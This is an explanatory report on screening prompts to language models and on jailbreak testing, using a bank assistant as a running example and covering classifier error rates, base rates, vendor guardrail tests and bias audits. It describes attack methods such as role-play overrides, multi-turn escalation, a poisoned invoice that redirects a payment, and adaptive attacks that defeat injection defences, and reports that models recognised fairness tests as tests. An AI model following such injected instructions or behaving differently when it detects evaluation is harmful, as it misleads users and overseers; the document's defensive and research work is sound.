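# Input validators and jailbreak testing: what screening prompts and attacking a model can each show

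## Screening prompts and attacking the model: the two activities

Input validation and jailbreak testing are two practices in the security of large language models, the programs behind chatbots. An input validator screens the messages people send to a model and blocks or alters those that look suspicious. In a jailbreak test, people attack the model, with its owner's permission, to find out whether they can word a prompt that gets it to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Both practices involve bad prompts, and both can produce a percentage of prompts or attacks blocked, so people can easily confuse their results.

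### The parts of a deployed system

Suppose a bank puts an assistant on its website. Customers use it to ask about fees, check a balance, or fill in a payment form from an uploaded invoice. Each message passes through four parts in turn, though the customer sees only one assistant.

An input validator is a program, usually a classifier (a program that sorts its inputs into categories), that inspects a message before the model receives it and passes, edits or blocks it. The bank's validator might pass a question about overdraft fees, blank out a card number that a customer pasted in by mistake, and block a request for a forged payslip. Mozilla.ai's *Taxonomy*, a vocabulary for describing these programs, which the trade calls guardrails, lists nine things they can look for, including prompt injection, toxic language, social bias and personal data (information that identifies a person). Some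 guardrails return only a yes or no, others return a risk score or a category, and some mark the part of the text at fault. Blanking out a card number requires a validator that marks the text, because a yes or no about the whole message doesn't show which part to remove.

The validator can itself be a language model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the company's classifiers as versions of its model, Claude, that engineers have prompted or specially trained to detect particular policy violations. For developers who build on Claude, Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends using a small model to classify each message as harmful or not. Sometimes the small model refuses to classify a message because the text triggers its own safety classifiers, and Anthropic advises treating that refusal as a verdict of harmful.

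If the message passes, the software combines it with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the bank's developers, such as to discuss only the bank's products and never reveal one customer's details to another. The model receives the instructions and message together as one sequence of text. The system prompt works only to the extent that the model follows it, because it can't inspect or block anything itself.

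The model comes next, with its refusal training, the part of its training that teaches it to decline harmful requests. The model's developer did this training before the bank bought access. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example of Claude, which the company trains to refuse requests about producing biological or chemical weapons. The assistant therefore works under two sets of rules, the bank's and the developer's, and refusal training covers the bank's policy on quoting loan rates only if that policy happens to coincide with something the developer also cared about.

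The output check comes last. It is the same kind of program as the validator, but it runs on the model's answer before the customer sees it. It can catch problems that no inspection of the customer's message would reveal, such as a stranger's address in the answer to a harmless question about a joint account.

The uploaded invoice, a fetched web page or a result from the bank's database reaches the model by a separate route, so a validator that checks only what the customer typed misses it. Anthropic therefore advises developers to run the same screen over whatever the model's tools return. In its worked example of a financial adviser chatbot, the system prompt instructs the main model to call a screening tool as its first step. The model has then already processed the message before any screening happens, and the screening happens only if the model follows the instruction. A bank that wants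 an input validator in the strict sense has to have ordinary software call it, rather than leaving the call to the model.

### A validator and a jailbreak test compared

A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model or its safeguards to allow what their makers built them to refuse. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term slightly more broadly, for structured testing that often adopts adversarial methods and may also find unforeseen flaws. A jailbreak test is narrower than red teaming and consists of a planned series of attempts, with the owner's consent, to obtain particular forbidden results by prompting.

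For the bank, the testers first agree on the forbidden results, such as instructions for forging a payslip or another customer's balance. They then send the model messages and revise them after reading the replies. One common technique is the role-play override, which gives the model a persona that conflicts with its rules. Another is a chain of prompts that starts innocently and moves towards the forbidden subject over several turns. A human or machine judge decides whether a reply actually contains a forbidden result. NIST also describes an automated version in which one model writes the attacks, a second receives them and a third judges the replies, so no person has to refine the attempts.

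| | Input validator | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A message | The behaviour of the model, or of the whole system |
| Where the inputs come from | Ordinary traffic, with the odd attacker in it | An opponent who writes them to cause a failure |
| When it runs | On every message, as long as the service is up | In a campaign with a beginning and an end |
| What it produces | A verdict | A demonstrated failure, or a record of attempts that did not work |
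| What claim it supports | This message resembles what the classifier's builders wanted to catch | This system can, or in these attempts did not, produce the forbidden result |

A validator's verdict on a message may be a poor guide to how the model would respond to it. In the prompt Anthropic suggests for screening tool results, the classifier bases its verdict on whether the text contains instructions aimed at the assistant, "not on whether they would succeed". This is sensible, because the classifier can't run the main model to find out. But the bank's validator will therefore block some messages that the model would have refused anyway, and pass some that lead to a leak. NIST describes a multi-turn attack called Crescendo that includes seemingly benign messages, and a validator that checks messages one at a time may find nothing to flag in most of them. Giving the validator the whole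 conversation helps, but it still judges the text rather than the model's behaviour.

The two activities also give the bank different evidence. A month of validator logs is evidence about the traffic, such as how many messages looked like attacks and of what kind. The bank needs the classifier's error rates to estimate how many really were attacks. A jailbreak test is evidence about the assistant. One successful attack proves that the assistant can fail in that way, because others can check the transcript. If no attack succeeds, the bank learns much less. NIST warns that current evaluations can miss weaknesses open to attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck", and that any result holds only for the time of the test, since new attacks appear and developers change their models.

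A validator is a defence whose mistakes affect every customer, while a jailbreak test is a measurement that protects nobody until the bank acts on the results.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. People often use the term interchangeably with "jailbreak", but *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by who is working against whom. In a jailbreak the user goes against the intent of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection a bad actor turns the system away from what the user wanted. Jailbreaks usually aim for content that endangers the public at large, whereas injections usually target particular people, leaking their private data or changing their files.

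A customer who coaxes the bank's assistant into explaining how to forge a payslip has jailbroken it. Suppose instead that a fraudster sends a customer an invoice containing an instruction for any AI system that reads it to direct the payment to a different account. The customer uploads the invoice in good faith, and the assistant fills in the form with the fraudster's details. In this case the customer is the victim and typed nothing wrong.

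Other writers define prompt injection by how it works. NIST defines it as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, also insists that an attack is not prompt injection unless trusted and untrusted text are joined. He chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a field meant for data. Under this definition, the user can be the attacker. A customer who types instructions that override the bank's system prompt, perhaps to make the assistant promise a loan rate that does not exist, has committed what NIST calls direct prompt injection. This differs from the poisoned invoice, which is indirect prompt injection. The customer's act is also a jailbreak, because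 it breaks the developer's rules.

Some authorities do not separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, treats jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection in its 2025 entry, according to the tutorial site Real Python. The trade publication SC Media reports that OWASP tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023, and by 2025 had broadened the concept and distinguished direct from indirect attacks more clearly. Mozilla.ai's *Taxonomy* puts jailbreaking and prompt injection under a single heading. Even NIST, which defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user, lists jailbreaking among the techniques of indirect injection. NIST's definition and list are consistent only if "jailbreak" sometimes means a technique and sometimes the purpose of the person using it.

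For the bank, asking who the attacker is is more useful than asking how the text was joined, because the answer determines whether to screen the customer's message or the documents and tool results. The distinction also matters when buying software. Willison warns that a product sold as a prompt injection detector, but trained on jailbreaks, may block a sentimental story wrapped around a request for a weapon recipe and let through a plain instruction to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a stranger. Such an instruction need not contain any suspicious words, and it is an attack only because it was written by someone other than the mailbox's owner, who could legitimately give the same command.

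Willison also considers injection much more dangerous than jailbreaking, because the damage from injection grows with what the application can access, while a jailbreak usually results in an embarrassing screenshot. He seems right about an assistant that fills in payment forms. His ranking is less convincing for a general-purpose model that has to refuse requests about biological weapons.

### Three hard cases

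A validator trained to spot jailbreaks is still a validator, even though its training examples may well come from earlier jailbreak tests, because it inspects every message and returns a verdict. The verdict "this looks like a jailbreak" describes only the message. Finding out whether the attack would have worked requires letting the message through to the model, preferably not on the live system. Attackers can also target the validator itself. NIST notes that detection systems of this kind are vulnerable, and that their failures may be correlated with those of the model they guard. This is a particular worry when the validator is closely related to the model, since a disguise that works on one has a fair chance of working on the other.

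A fixed list of old jailbreaks is harder to classify. Software engineers rerun old failures after every change to make sure that none has come back, and call this a regression test. The bank could do the same with a few hundred published jailbreaks each time it edits the system prompt. If the prompts go to the assistant and a judge reads the replies, this counts as a jailbreak test, because it examines behaviour and can demonstrate a failure. Sending the prompts only to the validator measures how many known attacks it flags, but does not show how the model would have replied. The prompts were written some time ago against other systems, so neither version involves a live opponent who can respond to the bank's defences.

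Nasr and colleagues object strongly to treating such lists as evidence that a defence is robust, and their results support them. They tested two defences against prompt injection, one that marks off trusted text and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. A benchmark's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted its attacks to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. The lists are still useful for regression testing, because an old jailbreak that works again is a real failure and is easy to find. If none of the prompts work, the test shows only that those prompts failed against that version.

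Finally, a customer asks the bank's assistant to play a telephone scammer so that her elderly father can practise hanging up. Role-play is on NIST's list of jailbreak techniques, and a classifier that has seen many persona attacks might well flag the message. But her request is not a jailbreak, because she wants nothing that the bank or the model's developer forbids, so a validator that blocks it has made an error. A judge in a jailbreak test would score the same exchange as no failure, provided the scammer's lines stayed within the rules.

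Role-play can also cause trouble when nobody intends it. Willison describes a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of one of his software tools. When someone asked it for the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a gerbil. The search component had found nothing relevant, so it gave the model the nearest match, some release notes in which a sample command told a model to pretend to be a witty gerbil. Willison calls this an accidental indirect prompt injection attack. The mechanism was the same as in a deliberate attack, but the incident doesn't count as an injection if an injection needs an attacker. A screen that looked only for instructions in the retrieved text would have been right to flag the release notes, even though the person who wrote them had done nothing wrong.

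## What a classifier's verdict on a prompt means

If the bank's validator flags about 10,000 messages in a month, nearly a thousand of them could be real attacks, or only about ten, even if the validator does well in tests. To tell which, the bank has to know what makes the validator flag a message, how often it misses attacks, how often it flags harmless messages, and how rare attacks are among its customers' messages.

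### From labelled examples to a decision

Training a classifier starts with messages that people have sorted into harmless and bad. The training adjusts the classifier until it tends to give the bad messages higher scores. The classifier then gives each new message a score, often between 0 and 1, that reflects how closely the message resembles the bad examples.

Someone has to choose a threshold to turn scores into verdicts. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) reports people keeping the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suited their task. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) instead decide what share of harmless messages they are willing to flag, then score a sample of harmless messages and set the threshold so that only that share scores above it. With 200 harmless messages and a limit of 5%, ten would score above the threshold.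 Software then compares each new message's score with the threshold and passes, edits or blocks the message. The bank could also set two thresholds, blocking messages that score above the higher one and only logging those that score between the two.

A classifier's score means little without the threshold it is compared against. In *Gate AI*, a report on their own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) trained five copies of it on overlapping portions of the same data. The copies performed almost identically, but their best thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65. A score of 0.4 would therefore classify a prompt as an attack under the lowest threshold and as harmless under the highest.

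The choice of examples matters just as much. Tehabsim and colleagues studied detectors that read the guarded model's internal activity as it processes a prompt. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 examples, half of them malicious. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious examples with prompts built like one family of jailbreaks, which attach an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. With Meta's Llama 3 as the guarded model, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of eleven other families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With a model from Mistral, the same replacement reduced detection of the targeted family from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

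### Error rates and the base rate

Three fractions describe how well a classifier does on messages whose true labels are known:

- Detection rate (also called recall) = bad messages flagged ÷ all bad messages
- False positive rate = harmless messages flagged ÷ all harmless messages
- Precision = bad messages flagged ÷ all messages flagged

The bank employee who opens a flagged message needs the precision, because it is the chance that this message really is bad. Precision depends on the other two rates and on the base rate, the share of all messages that are bad before any screening. Writing d for the detection rate, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate:

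precision = d × b ÷ (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose the bank receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are bad and 999,000 are harmless. A validator that detects 95% of the bad messages and flags 1% of the harmless ones produces 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Its precision is 950 ÷ 10,940, or about 8.7%, so the employee sees ten or eleven harmless messages for every bad one. A pass is much more reliable than a flag, since only 50 of the 989,060 unflagged messages are bad, or about one in 20,000.

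If a rarer harm, such as a request for help building a bomb, appears in one message in 100,000, the million messages contain ten such requests. The same validator catches nine or ten of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 other messages, so its precision is about 0.095%, or one correct flag in roughly 1,050. Although the bad messages are a hundred times rarer than before, the total number of flags drops by less than a tenth.

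If one message in a thousand is bad, the false positive rate would have to be as low as about 0.095%, roughly the same as the base rate, for half the flags to be correct. That is hard for most classifiers to achieve.

Published results show the same effect. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports tests of one classifier on two collections of prompts, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. The classifier detected 86.3% of the bad prompts in WildGuardMix and 87.9% in ToxicChat, with false positive rates of 6.2% and 5.2%. Both rates were slightly better on ToxicChat, but precision there was 56.5%, against 91.6% on WildGuardMix. The difference comes from the base rates. About 7% of ToxicChat's test prompts are toxic, while the published error rates imply that about 44% of the WildGuardMix prompts were harmful. If one prompt in a thousand were bad,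 the classifier's ToxicChat error rates would give a precision of about 1.7%.

Many benchmarks report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, which is high only when both are high. F1 also depends on the base rate. Most of Goehausen and Sousa's test data consists of attacks, and a program that labelled every message an attack would get an F1 of 84.4% on it. A high F1 on a test set made up mostly of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier would perform on a service where attacks are rare.

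### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more bad messages but also flags more harmless ones. The table shows the effect on the bank's million messages at a base rate of one in a thousand. The middle row repeats the earlier example, and the rates in the other two are made up for illustration.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
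|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 5% | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Original | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| Higher | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | 999 | 41% |

The best row depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* recommends leaning towards fewer false positives for consumer chat and creative tools, and towards more detection for child safety and clinical products. Goehausen and Sousa limit false positives to 1% because, they report, people start to ignore or bypass a detector with a higher rate.

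Raising the threshold can reduce a real detector's catch rate far more than the table suggests. Tehabsim and colleagues tested twelve families of published jailbreaks against detectors on four fairly old, small chat models. On Llama 3, the detector MTK scored a randomly chosen jailbreak higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt about 96% of the time, averaged over the families. That is an excellent result on this measure, which is known as AUROC. MTK caught 74.2% of the jailbreaks on average when allowed to flag 5% of harmless prompts, but only 17.4% when allowed to flag 1%. At the 1% limit, no detector that reads the model's internal activity averaged better than 41.6%, so the 95% in the bank's example is generous for detectors of this kind.

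The change can also be abrupt. On Llama 2, MTK's detection of the family with optimised strings jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. The scores for that family were bunched just below the original threshold.

MTK's results depended heavily on which harmless messages were used to set its threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set the threshold for 5% false positives on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. When they applied it to real users' prompts from ToxicChat, the false positive rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. On Llama 2, the Dolly threshold gave an average detection rate of 96.5% but flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. Resetting the threshold on real prompts reduced false positives to 5.4%, but detection fell to 57.0%, because much of the original detection rate had come from a threshold that was too low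 for real traffic.

### Rules, small classifiers and large models

The oldest kind of screener is a pattern rule, such as a list of forbidden phrases. It takes almost no compute and catches every exact match, but it can't distinguish a request to kill a person from a request to kill a frozen computer process. *StepShield* (2026) compared pattern rules with a language model acting as a judge, using records of AI agents' behaviour rather than user prompts. The rules detected 86% of the bad cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones. The model detected 95.4% of the bad cases and flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones.

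A statistical check can flag strange text without analysing its meaning. One such check measures perplexity, which is how improbable a passage is according to a language model. In Tehabsim and colleagues' tests, it caught every jailbreak with an optimised string on three of the four models, because those strings look like gibberish, but it did much worse on jailbreaks written in fluent prose.

Small classifiers learn from examples instead of fixed patterns. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) converts a message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and passes that to a simple classifier. The versions it tested detected around 95% of harmful prompts. Such classifiers can recognise a familiar request in new words, but only for the kinds of harm in their training data. In Islam and colleagues' comparison, Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small Meta model that guards against attacks on models,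 had an F1 of 8.5% on AEGIS2.0, a set of prompts with general safety labels. Llama Guard 3, Meta's much larger content classifier, scored 77.3%. A screener can thus do badly on a test because its builders designed it for a different problem.

Fine-tuned language models with several billion parameters usually handle context better, but not always. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) tested four published safety classifiers with false positives held at 1%. Google's ShieldGemma detected 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones contained alarming words in innocent contexts. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, detected at least 97.5% in every combination.

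The bank could also ask a large general-purpose model to classify each message, with no special training. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) found that this beat every specialised product it tested, which often reacted to superficial patterns rather than actual harm. But in the newer *BELLS-O* (2026), specialised classifiers detected harmful content as well as the leading general models did, and faster. General models did better on jailbreaks, while two dedicated detectors did better on prompt injection. Within a family of general models, the newer or larger ones mostly raised fewer false alarms but caught hardly any more. Larger specialised models don't always detect more either. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared 14 of them on 79,331 samples, and a model with 4 billion parameters had the highest detection rate, 84.0%, ahead of models with 12 and 20 billion.

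### Latency and cost

Screening delays every message, including the harmless ones. The times below come from different hardware, so only the two results from Islam and colleagues are directly comparable with each other.

| Screener | Time per message | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding and simple classifier | 41 ms (median) | *Reflex-Guard* |
| Fine-tuned model, 7–9 billion parameters | 50–90 ms | *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* |
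| 8-billion-parameter model, verdict without reasoning | 67 ms | Islam and colleagues |
| 8-billion-parameter model, written reasoning first | 664 ms | Islam and colleagues |

Islam and colleagues' screener writes out a case for the message being safe and a case for its being unsafe, then weighs them. This takes about ten times as long as giving a verdict directly. The full method raised F1 by 0.2 to 6.3 points in eight of nine pairings of training and test data, and lowered it by 3.2 points in the ninth. The method also changes how training weights different parts of the output, so the gains can't all be attributed to reasoning. *RealGuard* (2026) avoids most of the delay by doing the reasoning inside the model instead of writing it out. Its largest version takes 57 ms, against 792 ms for an earlier reasoning screener, and has a slightly better F1 on requests.

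The fastest screener can reject many legitimate requests. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a search for a model to keep AI agents within their assigned jobs. A small model took 81 ms and approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, while the model its developers chose took 95 ms and approved 99% to 100%.

Artificial Analysis made the broadest recent comparison of speed and quality. It ran specialist classifiers, moderation services and two general models on the same 7,232 prompts, and timed each model on 450 of them, one request at a time. NVIDIA was a partner in the project and has several models in the comparison, though Artificial Analysis describes its analysis as independent. The headline score averages F1 over three datasets with different base rates (one is about 7% toxic, another 44% unsafe), so it has the same base-rate problem. An input check can often run alongside the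 main model, so the customer may not notice the delay, but an output check may have to hold back the answer until it finishes.

Prices vary more than speeds. Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026) compares small "decision models", which specialise in cheap classification, with general models on 534 varied decisions, not specifically safety screening. The top-ranked decision model, Jev, cost $0.040 per thousand decisions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna $0.242, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash $0.594. At those rates, screening the bank's million messages would cost $40, $242 and $594 respectively. Employees would need about 180 hours to spend a minute on each of the 10,940 flags in the first example, so a more expensive classifier with fewer false positives could easily cost less overall.

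### A test of three commercial platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* measured both kinds of error on the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products and advertises them in the report, and so stood to gain from finding weaknesses. The team finished the tests before March 10, 2025, and the platforms may have changed a lot since.

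The testers switched on every safety filter at its strictest setting and used the same underlying model on all three platforms. They sent 1,000 harmless prompts, including general knowledge questions, maths problems, requests to review code, and some innocent uses of words like "kill". They also sent 123 jailbreak prompts from a public benchmark, all of which human evaluators had judged to have worked before. The last two columns below apply the measured rates to a million messages, of which one in a thousand is bad.

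| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreak prompts blocked | False flags per million messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) | 65 of 123 (53%) | about 1,000 | 35% |
| 2 | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) | 112 of 123 (91%) | about 6,000 | 13% |
| 3 | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) | 114 of 123 (93%) | about 131,000 | 0.7% |

Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but also blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Requests to review ordinary code accounted for all of the false positives on Platforms 1 and 2 and for 25 on Platform 3, where another 95 were maths questions. The prompts that got past the input filters included role-play scenarios and indirect requests that disguised what the user wanted.

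The output filters caught two harmful answers on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. Unit 42 points out that the model itself often refused, which left the filter with nothing to block, so these low counts don't necessarily mean the filters performed badly.

The precision figure for Platform 1 is especially uncertain. With one false positive in 1,000 prompts, the true false positive rate could plausibly be between about 0.003% and 0.56%, which would put precision anywhere from 95% down to 9%. Measuring such a low rate reliably takes tens of thousands of harmless prompts. The detection rates are also somewhat uncertain, because the jailbreaks were public and a vendor could have trained its filter on them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) checks a released injection detector for this kind of overlap.

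### What the bank can forecast from error rates

Error rates from a test can predict error rates on traffic that resembles the test set. If the bank's customers never ask about algebra, most of Platform 3's false positives would disappear. If they often paste in computer code, Platform 2's error rate might exceed 0.6%. The bank would therefore do best to measure the rates on its own messages.

A company can easily estimate the classifier's precision by having someone read a random sample of the flagged messages. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because the missed attacks are among the messages that passed. In the first example, an employee who read 10,000 of those messages would find 0.5 attacks on average.

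Privacy rules may prevent even this. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in the Microsoft study *CorrectGuard*, describe services whose operators can see a guardrail's decisions but may not read the messages to check them. They ran three openly available guardrails on 13 public datasets and found average detection rates of only 41%, 54% and 51%, with false positive rates of 10%, 7% and 6%. Several of the datasets consist of prompt injections, which probably explains some of the missed detections. They then had a second model judge whether each decision was correct, using labelled examples from other datasets. For the weakest guardrail, GPT-5.4 judged 84% of the decisions correctly, whereas assuming the guardrail was always right would have been correct 58% of the time. The method did better than that assumption on 11 of the 13 datasets for that guardrail, but on only six for another, so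 the bank couldn't count on it with unfamiliar traffic.

Predicting a classifier's error rates in use from its test results assumes that nobody words messages to evade it. This is reasonable for the false positive rate, since people asking about overdraft fees don't choose their words with the classifier in mind. But the detection rate is an average over the bad messages in the test set, and an attacker can send different ones. If one wording gets through, the attacker can send it a thousand times, and a validator that detected 95% of bad messages in testing would miss all thousand.

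## Screening for bias

Even a perfect validator would check messages one at a time, and whether that is enough to find bias depends on what the bank means by the word. A customer might write something prejudiced to the assistant, such as that no immigrant should get a mortgage, and an input validator can look for that kind of wording. The assistant might write something prejudiced in reply, and an output check can look for that. Or the assistant might answer everyone politely but give worse advice to people with certain names. This unequal treatment is a pattern across many answers, and it may not show in the wording of any of them.

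Product descriptions often conflate these meanings. *Taxonomy* has a single category for "social bias / fairness". Guardrails AI, which distributes ready-made validators, offers an output check for biased language and suggests using it to "ensure fairness of model output across various demographic groups". The check analyzes only wording, so it can ensure fairness only if fair wording guarantees fair treatment.

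### What bias and toxicity classifiers detect

Bias and toxicity classifiers use scores and thresholds, as other validators do. Protect AI's *Bias Detection Scanner* uses a small model trained on biased statements. In an example from Enkrypt AI, another vendor, the product flags a prompt stating that all programmers are men and that women can't code, and suggests a neutral replacement. Dataiku's *Bias Detection* warns that its small model has a "significant false positive rate"; customers can add a larger model to check the flags.

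What these products catch depends on what their builders labelled as bias. OPEA's *Bias Detection Microservice* defines it as "inappropriate subjectivity", which includes wording that subtly makes a claim more or less believable. A classifier trained on that definition might flag an angry complaint about overdraft fees but let through a stereotype written in neutral language. Two bias validators can therefore disagree about a message even when both work as intended.

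Toxicity labels record the labellers' reactions. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. They told some workers when a tweet was probably in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans though not exclusive to them. These workers rated how offensive such tweets could be to anyone at an average of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 among workers who saw only the text. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that ratings also varied with the raters' beliefs. For anti-Black language, scores from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity service, matched the ratings of people with more racist beliefs better than those of other raters.

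### Why a verdict on one message can't show unequal treatment

The argument has four premises:

1. A system treats people unequally if it gives different results to people who differ in race or sex, say, but not in anything that should affect the decision.
2. Finding such a difference takes at least two results to compare.
3. A validator's verdict depends on one message.
4. A system that treats everyone alike and a system that doesn't can both produce that message.

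So the bank can't tell from the verdict which system it has. The fourth premise has a partial exception. If the assistant writes that it is rejecting an applicant because she is a woman, the bank has strong evidence from a single answer and should act on it. But to confirm that her sex made the difference, the bank still has to find out what the assistant would have written about a man with the same record.

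Suppose the bank also uses the model to rate applicants for a job at a branch. Two CVs are identical except for the names, Emily Baker and Lakisha Baker. The validator correctly passes both, since a work history contains nothing prejudiced. The model gives Emily 7 out of 10 and Lakisha 6, and writes under each score that the candidate has solid customer experience but knows little about lending. The output check also correctly passes both answers. If the bank interviews everyone who scores 7 or more, only Emily gets an interview. Nobody could detect this from the four verdicts, or from a year of such verdicts, because they don't include the scores.

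### Paired testing and the sample it needs

A paired test, also called a counterfactual test, checks whether a model treats groups unequally. The tester makes two copies of each CV that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and sends each copy to the model in a separate conversation with the same instructions. The tester repeats this comparison many times, because a model can give different answers to the same request and a single pair therefore doesn't prove unequal treatment. Sending some CVs twice without changes shows how much the answers vary anyway, and using many names for each group prevents one unusual name from deciding the result.

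Suppose the model accepts 50% of the CVs with one group's names and 45% of those with the other's. Testers conventionally accept a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). Writing p and q for the two acceptance rates, the number of cases needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)²

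The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. For 50% and 45%, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,560 cases in each group. Smaller gaps need far more cases, with about 39,000 in each group to tell 50% from 49%.

The formula treats the two groups as unrelated samples, so it tends to overestimate how many pairs a paired test needs. Only pairs in which the two copies of a CV get different decisions contribute to the gap, and the usual test, McNemar's, compares how many of these favour each group. If 7.5% of all pairs favoured one group and 2.5% the other, about 310 pairs would be enough to detect the five-point gap. But the bank can't know how often decisions will differ until it has run some pairs, so 1,560 is a sensible number to plan for.

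### Recent results

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a paired test of fourteen models. The test used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, with four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in a pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively White. The model had to say yes or no to offering each candidate a phone interview.

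GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. It made different decisions for the two names in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four, including GPT-5.4 mini, showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but the older generation includes only one model.

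In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names on each of twelve profiles per field and made 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error.

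Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model the request it had earlier been given to rank identical applications and asked what the request was for. In 89% of the answers, it was called a test of fairness or bias. Because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it, the researchers also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality. The models identified this version as a test only about 2% of the time, and the researchers still found no significant gap between names. This is reassuring about bias based on names, but only for the prompts they used.

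Other prompts and signals have produced larger gaps. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with models that showed almost no bias when told not to discriminate. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates.

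In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) found that all 19 models tested rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with White names. But all 19 judged fewer texts hireable when they were written in African American English than when the same content was in standard English, by about 30 percentage points on average. A test that varied only the names would have missed the dialect bias.

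The bias found can also depend on what the model is asked to decide. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average for the male versions, whereas most of the models Gao and colleagues tested favoured women for interviews. Part of the salary gap came from adjectives that Keita and colleagues added to the résumés, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The bank would learn most from testing its own prompt and the decision it actually makes.

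### Whether screening the wording still helps

Screening wording can still prevent harm. An output check that blocks an insult spares the customer from reading it, regardless of how the model treats her loan application. But screening mostly works on open insults. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. Amazon's service missed 8.1% of the toxic comments in a collection of mostly explicit ones, but 51.9% in a partly machine-written collection of veiled prejudice.

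There is little evidence that screening reduces unequal treatment. Karvonen and Marks examined cases where interview rates differed significantly by race or gender. They used keywords and a second language model to search the models' written justifications for mentions of either, and found none. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed. Its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a screen for prejudiced wording would have had nothing to block.

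### Unequal errors of the classifiers

A screen can also treat customers unequally by making more mistakes about some than others. Sap and colleagues gave the best-known early evidence, using a classifier trained on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. Among tweets the workers had not labelled offensive, it flagged as offensive 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in English more typical of White users. The real difference may be larger, because the comparison treats the workers' labels as correct, and those labels were already biased against the dialect. Changing the threshold doesn't necessarily help. *How AI Fails* (2025) found that another toxicity model had a higher false positive rate for African American English at nearly every threshold.

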